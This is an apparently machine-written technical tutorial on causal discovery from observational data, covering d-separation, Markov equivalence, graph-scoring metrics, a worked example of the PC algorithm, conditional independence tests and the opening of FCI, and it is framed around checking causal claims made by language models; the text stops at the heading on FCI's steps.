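# Causal discovery from observational data, and its use in judging causal claims made by AI

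## What a causal graph says and what data can tell about it

Causal discovery is the attempt to infer from data which variables cause which others. The data usually come as a table in which each row is a person or a day and each column is a variable. They are usually observational, meaning that nobody set any of the values on purpose. Researchers use causal discovery when an experiment would be too slow, too expensive or harmful. The result is a graph of variables joined by arrows or, more often, a set of graphs that fit the data equally well.

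When a doctor, a journalist or a language model (an AI system that produces text) claims that X causes Y, there may be no experiment to check the claim against, only a table in which X and Y tend to go together. The problem is to work out how far the table can support the claim. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) separates two ways of arriving at a causal claim. One is empirical knowledge, such as knowing that a hot stove burns, and the other is formal reasoning, which derives causal conclusions from a pattern of correlations, whatever the variables are. Researchers developed the rules for formal reasoning between about 1918 and 1990.

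### What an arrow means

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of Cheryl, who has a potassium deficiency on one day in five. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9. On other days both probabilities are 0.1. She would have migraines on 26 percent of days whether she made herself eat a banana every day or gave them up. But if she only recorded what she normally did, she would find migraines on about 65 percent of the days she ate a banana and 12 percent of the rest, which could look like strong evidence that bananas cause her migraines.

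The probability of a migraine is 65 percent when an observer sees her eat a banana, and 26 percent when an intervention makes her eat one. An intervention sets a variable by some means that overrides its usual causes and leaves everything else alone. Randomised trials aim to do this by using a coin flip to decide who takes the drug, so that education and health insurance no longer affect who takes it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the two probabilities as P(migraine | banana) and P(migraine | do(banana)).

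An arrow from X to Y means that intervening to change X makes a difference to Y when every other variable in the graph is held at some suitable value. X is then a direct cause of Y, and whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the graph includes. Geiger and Pearl (1988), in *On the Logic of Causal Models*, use the example of rain, a wet pavement and a man who slips. In the graph rain → wet pavement → slip, rain is an indirect cause, because it makes nobody slip if the pavement is covered. In a graph without the pavement, rain is a direct cause of slipping. "X causes Y" and "there is an arrow from X to Y" are therefore different claims, and a test that confuses them will mark some true statements wrong.

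A claim can also pick the right two variables but reverse cause and effect, such as the claim that discoloured teeth cause smoking. Smokers do tend to have discoloured teeth, but *Axiomatization of Interventional Probability Distributions* (2023) points out that making people smoke would change their teeth, while whitening their teeth would not affect their smoking. In Cheryl's case, potassium deficiency is a confounder, a common cause of both variables, and neither variable causes the other.

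### Where the graphs came from

The American geneticist Sewall Wright devised path diagrams in 1918. Two years later he used one to estimate how much heredity and environment contribute to the coat patterns of guinea pigs. According to Dong (2024), in *Wright's path analysis*, he attributed 42.2 percent to heredity, 57.5 percent to irregularities of development and very little to environment. Wright drew the arrows from what biologists already knew about inheritance, and used correlations only to measure their strength. Where the arrows were in doubt, he claimed only that the method could trace the consequences of a hypothesis about them, in the opening of his 1921 paper, which Shipley (2000) reproduces in *Sewall Wright, path analysis and d-separation*. Statisticians largely ignored the method, partly because Karl Pearson, who dominated the field, regarded causation as a special case of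 correlation.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach linked causal arrows to probabilities in a posthumous 1956 book. His common cause principle holds that if two events correlate and neither causes the other, they share a cause, and that the correlation disappears given that cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives figures for his example of two actors who eat together and sometimes fall ill together. Both are ill on 7.3 percent of nights, compared with 2.9 percent if their illnesses were unrelated. On nights when the food was bad, each is ill with probability 0.8 and both with probability 0.64, which is 0.8 × 0.8, so their illnesses are independent on those nights. In the 1980s Pearl and his students began using graphs to store such facts about independence compactly in a computer, and in 1985 Pearl stated d-separation, the rule for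 reading them off a graph.

### From a graph to independences

Two variables X and Y are independent if learning one gives no information about the other. They are conditionally independent given Z if this holds among cases with the same value of Z, that is, if P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) P(y | z).

The graphs in question are directed acyclic graphs, or DAGs. Every link is an arrow, and no route along the arrows leads back to its starting point. Geiger and Pearl's pavement example becomes a slightly richer DAG with the addition of a broken pipe as a second cause of the wet pavement:

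rain → wet pavement ← broken pipe, and wet pavement → slip.

A path is any sequence of links between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A path through wet pavement connects rain and the broken pipe, even though neither affects the other. Wet pavement is a collider on that path because both arrows point into it. It is not a collider on the path from rain to slip, because one arrow points into it and the other points out.

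Conditioning on a collider, a common effect of two variables, can create a correlation between them rather than remove one. Suppose that it rains on half of all days and a pipe leaks on half of all days, independently, and that either one wets the pavement and nothing else does. Across all days, knowing whether the pipe leaks doesn't help predict rain. Among days with a wet pavement, though, the probability of rain is 2/3, rising to 1 if the pipe is sound and dropping to 1/2 if it leaks. The same can happen when a collider determines who gets into the data. Jin and colleagues imagine a finding from several decades ago that female university students did better than male ones, at a time when women had to do exceptionally well to get into university. Sex and performance both affected admission, and data on university students include only people who were admitted.

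D-separation covers all these cases with one rule. A set of variables Z blocks a path if the path contains a non-collider that is in Z, or a collider that is not in Z and has nothing downstream of it in Z. Z d-separates X from Y if it blocks every path between them. So wet pavement d-separates rain from slip. The empty set d-separates rain from the broken pipe, but a set containing slip does not, because slipping is evidence of wet pavement.

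So far this is only a fact about a drawing. What connects it to data is the causal Markov condition: each variable is independent of its non-effects, given its direct causes. For a forecaster who knows the air pressure, for instance, the barometer adds nothing about the coming storm. An equivalent statement is that the joint probability splits into one factor per variable, which for the pavement graph gives

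P(rain, pipe, wet, slip) = P(rain) × P(pipe) × P(wet | rain, pipe) × P(slip | wet).

Under this condition, every d-separation in the graph implies a conditional independence in the distribution. Geiger and Pearl proved that the graph implies no other independences, so no rule can derive more of them from the graph alone.

The Markov condition is an assumption about the world, and philosophers have argued over it. Nancy Cartwright imagined a factory whose process produces a chemical with probability 0.8 and releases a pollutant whenever it produces the chemical. The process is the common cause of both, so the condition requires them to occur together with probability 0.64 given the process, but they do so with probability 0.8. Clark Glymour replied that no such factory exists. Defenders add that randomised trials already rely on the condition. When treatment assigned by coin flip correlates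 with recovery, experimenters conclude that the treatment works, which they could not do if causally unconnected variables might correlate anyway. For someone analysing a table of data, badly chosen variables are a more pressing danger. If the table records a common cause only as "high" or "low", some of the correlation that the cause produces will remain after conditioning on the recorded value.

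The Markov condition lets us infer independences from a graph, but inferring a graph from independences requires further assumptions. Faithfulness is the assumption that the distribution has no independences beyond those the graph implies. It would be violated if exercise burned calories but also raised appetite, and the two effects on weight cancelled exactly, so that exercise and weight looked unrelated. Researchers disagree about how safe this assumption is in practice. Causal sufficiency is the assumption that the data include every common cause of any two measured variables. A diary that records bananas and migraines but not potassium violates it.

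### Graphs that no independence can tell apart

With only two variables, the direction of an arrow is out of reach. By Bayes' rule,

P(x) P(y | x) = P(x, y) = P(y) P(x | y).

The left side of the equation describes how X → Y generates the data, and the right side describes how Y → X does, so any table that one graph could produce, the other could produce as well. More rows do not help, because the equation holds for the exact probabilities. Independence relations alone cannot distinguish the two graphs, but some later methods do so with extra assumptions about the form of the relation, for example that it is nonlinear with independent additive noise.

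A third variable changes the situation. Here are the four ways to link X to Y and Y to Z, with no link between X and Z:

| Graph | X and Z, ignoring Y | X and Z, given Y |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | dependent | independent |
| X ← Y ← Z | dependent | independent |
| X ← Y → Z | dependent | independent |
| X → Y ← Z | independent | dependent |

The first three agree for the same reason as in the two-variable case. The chain X → Y → Z has the recipe P(x) P(y | x) P(z | y). Bayes' rule turns this into P(y) P(x | y) P(z | y), the recipe for the common cause, and then into P(z) P(y | z) P(x | y), the recipe for the reversed chain. It cannot turn any of these into the collider's recipe, P(x) P(z) P(y | x, z).

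Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, start from these four graphs and give a theorem for the general case. Two DAGs imply the same independences exactly when they have the same skeleton and the same v-structures. The skeleton is the graph without its arrowheads, and a v-structure is a collider whose two causes have no link between them. *Algebraic implicitization techniques in the graphical models program* (2026) credits Frydenberg with the theorem as well.

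Two variables have a link if and only if no set of other variables d-separates them, so the independences fix the skeleton. They also fix the v-structures. Suppose that A and B have no link but both have a link to C. Every set that d-separates A from B leaves out C if C is a collider between them, and includes C if it is not. Verma and Pearl show that two graphs with the same skeleton and v-structures have matching unblocked paths, so independences cannot distinguish them.

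All the DAGs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class. Three named variables can form 25 DAGs, which fall into 11 classes. Only four of these classes have a single member: the graph with no arrows and the three possible colliders. The six DAGs that link every pair of variables all fall into one class, so the independences don't determine the direction of any of their arrows. Larger graphs are ambiguous too. For six variables, Jin and colleagues counted 5,984 DAGs in 2,207 classes, treating graphs that differ only in their labels as one.

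The usual way to represent a whole class is a CPDAG (completed partially directed acyclic graph), which Verma and Pearl called a completed pattern. It has an arrow where the direction is the same in every member of the class and a plain line where the direction differs. *Improving Finite Sample Performance of Causal Discovery by Exploiting Temporal Structure* (2024) explains that a plain line between X and Y means either could be a direct cause of the other. It does not mean that causation runs both ways or that the evidence for a link is weak.

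A CPDAG can also contain arrows that are not part of a v-structure. If the table records only rain, wet pavement and slip, the CPDAG is rain — wet pavement — slip, with neither edge directed. If the table also records the broken pipe, rain and the pipe form a v-structure at wet pavement, which fixes two arrows. The third arrow must then run from wet pavement to slip, because the reverse would create a new v-structure with rain and imply different independences from those in the data. For someone checking the claim that wet pavements cause falls, a column for the pipe is therefore more useful than many more rows of the original three variables.

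That conclusion depends on causal sufficiency. Without it, the independences that identify X → Y ← Z also fit a graph in which X and Y share one hidden cause, Y and Z share another, and neither X nor Z affects Y.

### Scoring a graph against a reference

Researchers usually grade a proposed graph, whether it came from an algorithm or a language model, against a reference graph that they treat as correct. For example, the reference might be the pavement DAG, which has three arrows, and the proposed graph might have two. The arrow rain → wet pavement is correct, but wet pavement → broken pipe is backwards. The proposed graph also omits the arrow wet pavement → slip.

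Precision is the share of reported edges that are right, and recall is the share of true edges that the graph reports. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are. The values depend on whether direction counts:

| | Direction counts | Skeleton only |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1/2 | 2/2 |
| Recall | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| F1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Both conventions are in current use. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) counts a reversed arrow as an error, while a plain "F1" in *Composable Causality* (2026) refers to the skeleton. The same graph would score 0.4 in the first paper and 0.8 in the second, and the higher score is no evidence about whether X causes Y or Y causes X. A strict count of arrows also gives no credit to the correct CPDAG for the chain X → Y → Z, because both its edges are plain lines, although no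 method working from independences alone could have done better.

The structural Hamming distance (SHD) is the number of edges to add, delete or reverse to turn the proposed graph into the reference, so lower is better. Here it is 2, for one reversal and one addition, counting a reversal as one operation, as in *Mapping and Advancing the Scalability-Accuracy Frontier of Nonlinear Causal Discovery* (2026). SHD is lenient towards graphs with few edges. A blank graph is at distance 3 from the pavement DAG, while a graph with all three links, two of them reversed, plus two false ones would be at distance 4 and so rank below the blank one.

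## The PC algorithm: removing edges by independence tests

Under faithfulness, a full list of independences determines the CPDAG. An analyst has only a table of data, however, and testing for every independence separately would take too long. The PC algorithm, which dates from 1991, finds the CPDAG with a small share of the tests. Several later methods, including those that allow for hidden common causes, run it as their first stage.

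### Two groups and one idea

Most of the ideas behind the PC algorithm existed by the late 1980s. Statisticians had worked out how a DAG constrains a probability distribution, and Pearl's group had developed d-separation, but few of them thought that data could reveal which arrows were causal. Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, in the philosophy department at Carnegie Mellon University, were more hopeful. In *Automated Search for Causal Relations*, Spirtes, Glymour and colleagues write that Pearl hesitated at first, because an association between two measured variables might always come from an unmeasured confounder, and that they "did some nudging".

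By 1990 the Carnegie Mellon group had a search procedure called SGS, after Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, and Verma and Pearl had one called IC, short for inductive causation. Verma and Pearl credited the Carnegie Mellon group with a recovery algorithm of this kind and with an argument for assuming faithfulness. The argument is that, for any graph, the parameter values that create independences the graph does not imply have measure zero, so parameters drawn at random from a continuous range would almost never take those exact values, though they may come close.

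In 1983, Wermuth and Lauritzen described a procedure that recovers the graph if the user knows an order in which no later variable causes an earlier one. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines later aimed, among other things, to remove that requirement in *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, which presents both SGS and PC.

SGS applies the definition of a link directly. For each pair of variables, it searches every subset of the other variables for one that makes the pair independent, and it keeps the link only if it finds none. With 37 variables, there are 666 pairs and 2³⁵ subsets for each pair, or about 34 billion. Even with a faster computer, many of the tests would be unreliable because they condition on so many variables. For example, conditioning on ten yes-or-no variables splits a table of 1,000 rows into 1,024 groups, which leaves less than one row per group on average, too few to measure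 a correlation within each group.

PC, named for Peter and Clark, avoids most of these tests by drawing its conditioning sets only from variables that still have a link to one of the pair. Spirtes and Glymour tried it in 1991 on 20,000 rows of simulated data from ALARM, a medical monitoring network with 37 variables and 46 edges. The run took less than ten seconds on a workstation of the time. Fewer than 8 percent of the undirected edges were wrong, and the error rate for directions was 14 percent.

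### Removing edges

Take four variables. A and B are independent, each with variance 1. C is A + B plus noise, D is C plus noise, and each noise term has variance 1. All of them are Gaussian (normally distributed). The true graph is

A → C ← B, and C → D,

which has the same shape as the pavement graph with rain, a broken pipe, wet pavement and a slip.

C has variance 3 and D has variance 4. The correlation is 1/√3 = 0.577 between A and C, 1/√4 = 0.5 between A and D, and 3/√12 = 0.866 between C and D. B has the same correlations with C and D as A does, and A and B are uncorrelated.

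In Gaussian data, two variables are conditionally independent exactly when their partial correlation is zero. The partial correlation is what remains of their correlation after subtracting from each variable whatever the conditioning variables predict linearly. For A and D given C it is

ρ(A,D | C) = (ρ(A,D) − ρ(A,C) ρ(C,D)) / √((1 − ρ(A,C)²)(1 − ρ(C,D)²)).

The numerator is 0.5 − 0.577 × 0.866 = 0, so A and D are independent given C.

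A sample partial correlation r is never exactly zero, so PC needs a rule for deciding when it is close enough. Kalisch and Bühlmann (2007), in *Estimating High-Dimensional Directed Acyclic Graphs with the PC-Algorithm*, use Fisher's z-transform, z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). With n rows and k conditioning variables, the rule declares the pair dependent if

√(n − k − 3) × |z|

exceeds a cutoff, which is 2.58 at a significance level of 0.01. With 1,000 rows and no conditioning variables, this means treating any correlation smaller than about 0.08 as zero.

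PC begins with the complete graph, in which every pair has a plain line: six edges here. It first tests each pair with no conditioning variables, then with one, then with two. At each stage it considers only pairs that still have an edge, and it draws the conditioning variables from the current neighbours of one member of the pair. As soon as a test finds independence, PC deletes the edge and stores the conditioning set that produced it, called the separating set. These are the tests for the four variables, using the exact correlations with n = 1,000 (correlations in an actual sample would typically differ from them by 0.03 or less):

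| Conditioning variables | Pair | Partial correlation | Test statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, B | 0 | 0 | Delete A — B, store the empty set |
| None | A, C; also B, C | 0.577 | 20.8 | Keep |
| None | A, D; also B, D | 0.5 | 17.3 | Keep |
| None | C, D | 0.866 | 41.6 | Keep |
| One | A, C given D; also B, C given D | 0.333 | 10.9 | Keep |
| One | A, D given C; also B, D given C | 0 | 0 | Delete A — D and B — D, store {C} for each |
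| One | A, C given B; also B, C given A | 0.707 | 27.8 | Keep |
| One | C, D given A; also C, D given B | 0.816 | 36.2 | Keep |
| Two | A, C given B and D; also B, C given A and D | 0.5 | 17.3 | Keep |
| Two | C, D given A and B | 0.707 | 27.8 | Keep |

The search stops there because no variable has three neighbours besides the other variable in the pair being tested. The skeleton is A — C, B — C and C — D, which is correct. PC ran 17 different tests, while testing every pair given every subset of the other variables would have taken 24. This small saving becomes enormous with 37 variables.

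### Adding the arrowheads

PC then uses the stored separating sets to find the v-structures. For every pair of unlinked variables that share a neighbour, it marks that neighbour as a collider if and only if the neighbour is missing from the pair's separating set. A and B share the neighbour C, and their separating set is empty, so PC draws A → C ← B. A and D also share C, but C is in their separating set, so C isn't a collider between them.

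Verma and Pearl's procedure reaches the same answer but needs an additional test, which PC does not. It adds the shared neighbour, C, to the separating set and checks whether A and B are still independent. Here the partial correlation of A and B given C is −0.5, so they are not, and C must be a collider.

Some of the remaining plain lines may have only one possible direction, like the link between wet pavement and slipping in the pavement graph. Three rules find all of them:

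| Rule | If the graph contains | Then draw | Because the reverse would create |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | X → Y — Z, with X and Z unlinked | Y → Z | a new v-structure at Y |
| R2 | X → Y → Z, and X — Z | X → Z | a loop |
| R3 | X — Y → Z and X — W → Z, with Y and W unlinked, and X — Z | X → Z | a loop or a new v-structure at X |

R3 can be proved by contradiction. If the arrow ran from Z to X, then Y → Z → X would force Y → X to avoid a loop, and W → Z → X would likewise force W → X. Because Y and W have no link, X would then be the centre of a new v-structure.

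In the example, A → C — D matches R1 because A and D have no link, so PC draws C → D. All three edges now have the correct arrows, so R2 and R3 aren't needed.

Meek (1995) proved in *Causal inference and causal explanation with background knowledge* that if the skeleton and the v-structures are right, repeated use of R1, R2 and R3 orients every edge that has the same direction in all members of the equivalence class, and no others. A fourth rule is needed only when the user adds outside knowledge, such as an arrow that the graph must contain. Meek's result also settled a conjecture by Verma and Pearl about turning a CPDAG into a single DAG. One can pick a direction for any remaining undirected edge, reapply the rules, and repeat until every edge is directed, without backtracking.

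### The guarantee and its price

PC returns the correct CPDAG if four requirements listed by Spirtes and colleagues are met. Two are causal sufficiency and faithfulness. Every unit in the population must also have the same causal relations, which rules out a table that pools two groups with different graphs. Finally, the statistical decisions must be correct for the whole population. Spirtes and colleagues concede that real data often fail to meet these requirements, but they argue that most statistical models that medical and social scientists interpret causally need assumptions just as strong.

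PC can find a set that separates two unlinked variables by searching only among their neighbours. *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning* (Colombo and Maathuis, 2012) summarises the proof, which relies on the fact that if two variables in a DAG have no link, the direct causes of one or the other d-separate them. As long as its tests are correct, PC deletes only false edges, so each variable's direct causes always remain among its neighbours and PC will reach the set that separates the pair.

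The running time of PC depends mainly on how many neighbours the variables have. If there are p variables and none has more than q neighbours, the number of tests grows in the worst case as p to the power q. Kalisch and Bühlmann conclude that even in this worst case, PC can handle many variables if q is about 3 or less. The number of tests is often far below this bound, and they could handle graphs in which some variables had 30 neighbours. If a variable is linked to nearly all the others, the number of tests grows exponentially, as it does in SGS.

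A finite sample can't guarantee that every independence test gives the right answer. Kalisch and Bühlmann's main result is that PC still converges on the right graph as the sample grows, even when the table has far more columns than rows. The data must be Gaussian and faithful to a sparse DAG, and the number of columns can grow as any fixed power of the number of rows, n. If the number of neighbours stays bounded, the smallest non-zero partial correlation can also shrink as n grows, but only more slowly than 1/√n. Effects that nearly cancel can violate this last condition. When all the conditions hold, the probability of a wrong skeleton falls almost exponentially with n.

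The theorem can't be used to choose a significance level in practice, because the level in its proof depends on the smallest non-zero partial correlation, c, which nobody knows in advance. That level is 2(1 − Φ(c√n/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and n is the number of rows. In the four-variable example c is 1/3, so with 1,000 rows the level is about one in seven million, whereas analysts usually pick something like 0.01.

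### What goes wrong in a finite sample

The significance level is not an error rate for the edges in PC's output, though it is easily misread as one. In an ordinary test at the 0.01 level, independent variables would appear dependent only 1 percent of the time. But PC deletes an edge when a test fails to find dependence, which may happen only because the data has too few rows. An edge has to survive every test that PC runs on it, so true and false edges both have many chances to be deleted. How many of each remain depends on the graph, the strength of the effects and the number of tests. The share of wrong edges therefore need not be 1 percent, and the user cannot work it out from the significance level.

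Spirtes and colleagues treat the significance level only as a setting that guides the search. They usually run PC at several levels and see which features of the graph stay the same. A 2009 variant aims to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false edges among those reported, which is what users tend to want.

In an early use of PC, Spirtes and colleagues re-examined a claim by Timberlake and Williams, based on a regression on 72 countries, that foreign investment in the third world promotes dictatorship. They ran PC on the same four variables (investment, dictatorship, energy development and civil liberties) at a significance level of 0.12. In every linear Gaussian model that matched the output, the influence of investment on dictatorship was negative, if there was any. The regression seemed to have treated an effect of dictatorship as a cause of it. Spirtes and colleagues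 did not consider their own graph well supported, because there were so few countries and the assumptions about the distribution were doubtful, but they considered it at least as well supported as the regression. The result therefore cast doubt on the original claim without establishing a different one.

A single wrong test can damage other parts of the graph. In the four-variable example, about one sample in a hundred will show a correlation between A and B so large that the test finds them dependent. PC then keeps the edge between A and B, and no later test removes it, because A and B really are dependent given C, given D or given both. With that edge in place, C can't be the centre of a v-structure, and without a v-structure R1 can't orient any edges. The output has four undirected edges and no arrows. Someone checking the true claim that C causes D would find no support for its direction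 because of a chance correlation between A and B.

Short tables cause the opposite error. The partial correlation of A and C given D is 1/3, and with 60 rows the expected test statistic is almost exactly at the cutoff, so the test misses the dependence about half the time. When it does, PC deletes the true edge between A and C. PC normally also deletes the edge between A and D, correctly, because A and D are independent given C. A then has no edges, even though its correlation of 0.577 with C is easy to detect with 60 rows.

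### The order of the columns

Colombo and Maathuis found that the output can also depend on the order in which the variables appear in the table, which has nothing to do with causes. This happens because PC picks the sets it tries from a variable's current neighbours, and it updates the lists of neighbours after each deletion. In their example, X2 and X4 have no link and the set {X1, X3} separates them, but another test wrongly finds X3 and X4 independent. If PC comes to X2 and X4 first, it tries {X1, X3} and correctly deletes their edge. If it comes to X3 and X4 first, it deletes that edge, and X3 drops off X4's list of neighbours. X1 isn't on X2's list either, so PC never tries {X1, X3}, and the false edge between X2 and X4 stays.

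The order in which PC processes the variables hardly matters when there are few of them, but it can matter a great deal when there are many. Colombo and Maathuis ran PC on the activity of 5,361 genes in 63 yeast samples, using 25 random orderings of the genes. Each run returned about 5,000 edges. Roughly 1,500 edges appeared in every run, but about 2,000 appeared in at most half of the runs. They then used the graphs to predict which genes had large effects on which others, and compared the predictions with gene-deletion experiments. Predictions from some orderings were clearly better than chance, while those from others were indistinguishable from guessing.

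Colombo and Maathuis's remedy, PC-stable, changes only one step: it records every variable's neighbours at the start of each stage and uses those lists throughout. Deleting an edge therefore affects only later stages, which use larger conditioning sets. The skeleton no longer depends on the order of the columns, and the tests within a stage can run in parallel. PC-stable usually runs more tests and is slightly slower. In simulations with 1,000 variables and only 50 rows, it made fewer errors in the skeleton than the original algorithm at every significance level they tried. Both versions missed many true edges at most levels.

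The v-structures can depend on the order as well, because two variables may have several separating sets and PC stores whichever it finds first. If the tests were perfect, a shared neighbour would be in all of these sets or in none, but in a sample it may be in only some. A conservative version of PC checks all the separating sets it can find among the neighbours and leaves the v-structure undecided if the shared neighbour is in some but not others. Colombo and Maathuis found that this version decided very few cases, and proposed using the majority of the sets instead.

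Two v-structures can also contradict each other. In a chain W — X — Y — Z, the tests might imply that X and Y are both colliders, which would require the edge between them to point both ways. The R package pcalg kept whichever direction it had drawn last. Colombo and Maathuis proposed drawing a two-headed arrow instead, to mark the conflict between tests and not to make a causal claim. *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data* (2008) adds that PC's output may not be a valid CPDAG, because there may be no way to direct the remaining lines without making a loop or a new v-structure. An analyst who sees either problem knows that at least one test was wrong, but most wrong tests produce neither.

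### Tests for curved relations

All this assumed linear relations with Gaussian noise. If D were C² plus noise, the correlation between C and D would be zero. Even with more rows, PC using the Fisher test would delete the edge between them, although C directly causes D.

Zhang, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Kernel-based Conditional Independence Test and Application in Causal Discovery*, devised a test that doesn't require straight lines. It builds on a theorem of Daudin's from 1980. Take any function of X and Z and subtract whatever Z predicts of it, then do the same with any function of Y. X and Y are independent given Z exactly when the two remainders are uncorrelated, whichever functions one started with. Nobody can check every function one by one, but kernels make it possible to check a very large family at once. A kernel is a formula for how similar two values are. The test computes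 a matrix of similarities between the rows of the table for X (together with Z) and another for Y, removes from both what Z predicts, and multiplies them. The statistic is

T = (1/n) × trace(K(X|Z) K(Y|Z)),

where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. A large value of T indicates dependence.

Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 random graphs of four variables with nonlinear relations, at sample sizes from 100 to 700. PC found the correct equivalence class more often with the kernel test than with partial correlation or an older kernel method. But when the relations were linear and Gaussian, the kernel test missed many more dependences than partial correlation did. It also missed more as the conditioning set grew from one variable to five. PC deletes an edge when its test misses a dependence, so with a kernel test it will tend to lose true edges in densely connected parts of a graph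 unless the sample is large.

Better tests could not remove the problem entirely. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that no conditional independence test works for all continuous distributions. If a test has at most a 5 percent chance of reporting dependence for every such distribution in which X and Y are independent given Z, then it also has at most a 5 percent chance of reporting dependence for any in which they are dependent, however many rows there are. Such a test detects dependence no better than ignoring the data and reporting dependence at random 5 percent of the time.

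The reason is that a continuous Z can carry information in decimal places too fine for any sample to reveal. Whenever X and Y are dependent in the data, we can imagine a slightly altered Z whose later digits encode enough about X to explain its entire connection with Y. X and Y would then be independent given Z, yet the data would look practically the same. A test that never wrongly reports dependence in such cases therefore can't report it when the dependence is real.

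The result doesn't apply when Z takes only a few values, since one can then test for ordinary independence within each group of rows that share a value of Z. Ordinary independence is also testable for continuous variables, because shuffling one column shows how large a correlation chance alone would produce. The difficulty arises only when a test conditions on a continuous variable, which PC does in every stage after the first.

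Shah and Peters conclude that analysts need tests whose assumptions they can judge, and propose one called the generalised covariance measure. It predicts X from Z and Y from Z with any regression method, multiplies the two prediction errors in each row, and checks whether the average product differs from zero. The test is reliable if the regressions are accurate enough that the product of their mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. Analysts then have to judge whether a regression fits, which statisticians know how to discuss, instead of making an assumption about the whole joint distribution. The test can still miss a dependence that leaves the errors uncorrelated, such as one that is positive in half the rows and equally negative in the rest.

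This does not affect the four-variable example, which is linear and Gaussian by construction. In real continuous data, each edge deletion in PC relies on an assumption about the shape of the relations, as well as on faithfulness and causal sufficiency. Two analysts who share every causal assumption can get different graphs from the same data if one uses partial correlations and the other uses a kernel test.

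### PC in current use

Current software leaves many of these choices to the user. One example is Tetrad, the program that grew out of the Carnegie Mellon work. Its manual page, *PC — Peter–Clark Algorithm*, lists options to cap the size of the conditioning sets, orient v-structures conservatively, and control the false discovery rate instead of using a fixed significance level, as well as a setting for time series.

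*Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (Zheng, Verma and colleagues, including Spirtes, 2026) describes causal-learn+, an online platform that offers PC and a variant for tables with missing values. Users can choose Fisher's test, a version of it for missing values, two tests for categorical data or the kernel test. The platform improves the work around the algorithm. Language-model agents can point out missing values or explain what a test assumes, but they take no part in the tests or the orientation rules. The platform also records the settings behind each graph, so readers can see, for example, whether someone dropped a column before the search began.

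In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) have language models carry out the PC algorithm. They give a model a list of independences in words and ask it, in separate prompts, for the skeleton, the v-structures, the edges that Meek's rules orient, and a verdict on a causal claim. The list is correct by construction, so any mistake in the verdict comes from the model's reasoning, not from sampling error or the choice of independence test.

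## The FCI algorithm: allowing for hidden common causes

PC's guarantee depends on causal sufficiency, which means that the table includes every common cause of the variables in it. Jiji Zhang (2008), in *Causal Reasoning with Ancestral Graphs*, writes that in most real situations there is no reason to assume this. In his example, a study records income, smoking, parents' smoking, genotype and lung cancer, but not profession, which affects both income and smoking. The FCI (fast causal inference) algorithm modifies PC so that it doesn't need causal sufficiency. It still needs the Markov condition, faithfulness and correct independence tests.

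### What PC does when a cause is missing

Sometimes PC returns a wrong graph with no indication of an error. For example, it may draw X → Y ← Z when hidden causes produced both links. In other cases, a hidden cause produces a set of independences that no DAG over the measured variables can match.

Richardson and Spirtes (2002), in *Ancestral Graph Markov Models*, describe patients who receive two randomised treatments, one after the other. Each treatment affects only its own outcome, but the patient's underlying health, which nobody measured, affects both outcomes:

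treatment 1 → outcome 1 ← health → outcome 2 ← treatment 2.

Treatment 1 is independent of outcome 2, and treatment 2 is independent of outcome 1. PC finds the skeleton treatment 1 — outcome 1 — outcome 2 — treatment 2, and all the separating sets are empty. Because outcome 1 is not in the separating set of treatment 1 and outcome 2, PC makes it a collider, which requires an arrow from outcome 2 to outcome 1. PC makes outcome 2 a collider for the same reason, which requires the same edge to point in the opposite direction.

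Under causal sufficiency, a clash like this means at least one test was wrong. Here every test is right, so more data will not remove the clash. Software that keeps whichever arrow it drew last will report that one outcome causes the other, although neither does.

Fitting DAGs that respect the order of events doesn't help either. With enough data, the analyst will reject every DAG that implies an independence not found in the data, and settle on one with an extra arrow from treatment 1 to outcome 2, even though treatment 1 has no effect on outcome 2.

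### Graphs that leave the hidden variables out

Richardson and Spirtes defined ancestral graphs, which contain only the measured variables. A search over DAGs with hidden variables would cover infinitely many graphs, because there is no limit to how many hidden variables could be added.

An ancestral graph can have arrows, double-headed arrows (↔) and plain lines. It has no directed loops, a double-headed arrow never joins a variable to one of its causes, and a plain line never touches a variable that an arrowhead points to. D-separation works much as before, and a collider is any variable on a path where two arrowheads meet. The graph is a maximal ancestral graph, or MAG, if every missing edge corresponds to an independence.

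Every DAG with hidden variables has exactly one MAG. Two measured variables get an edge if no set of other measured variables d-separates them. The end of the edge at X gets a tail if X causes Y, directly or indirectly, and an arrowhead if it does not. (Plain lines arise only from selection bias, discussed below.)

Unlike an arrow in a DAG, an arrow in a MAG therefore doesn't always represent a direct effect. Suppose that a drug prevents strokes only by lowering blood pressure, and that unmeasured fitness affects both blood pressure and strokes. Blood pressure is a collider between the drug and fitness, so conditioning on it connects the drug to strokes through fitness. Without conditioning on it, the drug is still connected to strokes through its effect on blood pressure. No set of measured variables separates the drug from strokes, so the MAG has an arrow from the drug to strokes, although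 the drug has no direct effect on them.

Different MAGs can imply the same independences, just as different DAGs can. A partial ancestral graph, or PAG, represents all of them at once. A tail at X on the edge between X and Y means that X causes Y in every graph that fits, and an arrowhead at X means that X does not cause Y in any of them. A circle means that the graphs disagree. Without selection bias, the possible edges are:

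| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X → Y | X causes Y, perhaps through other variables. A hidden variable may also affect both. |
| X ↔ Y | Neither causes the other, and a hidden variable causes both. |
| X o→ Y | Y does not cause X. Either X causes Y, or a hidden variable causes both, or both are true. |
| X o–o Y | The independences do not settle whether X causes Y, Y causes X or neither. |

### The steps of FCI

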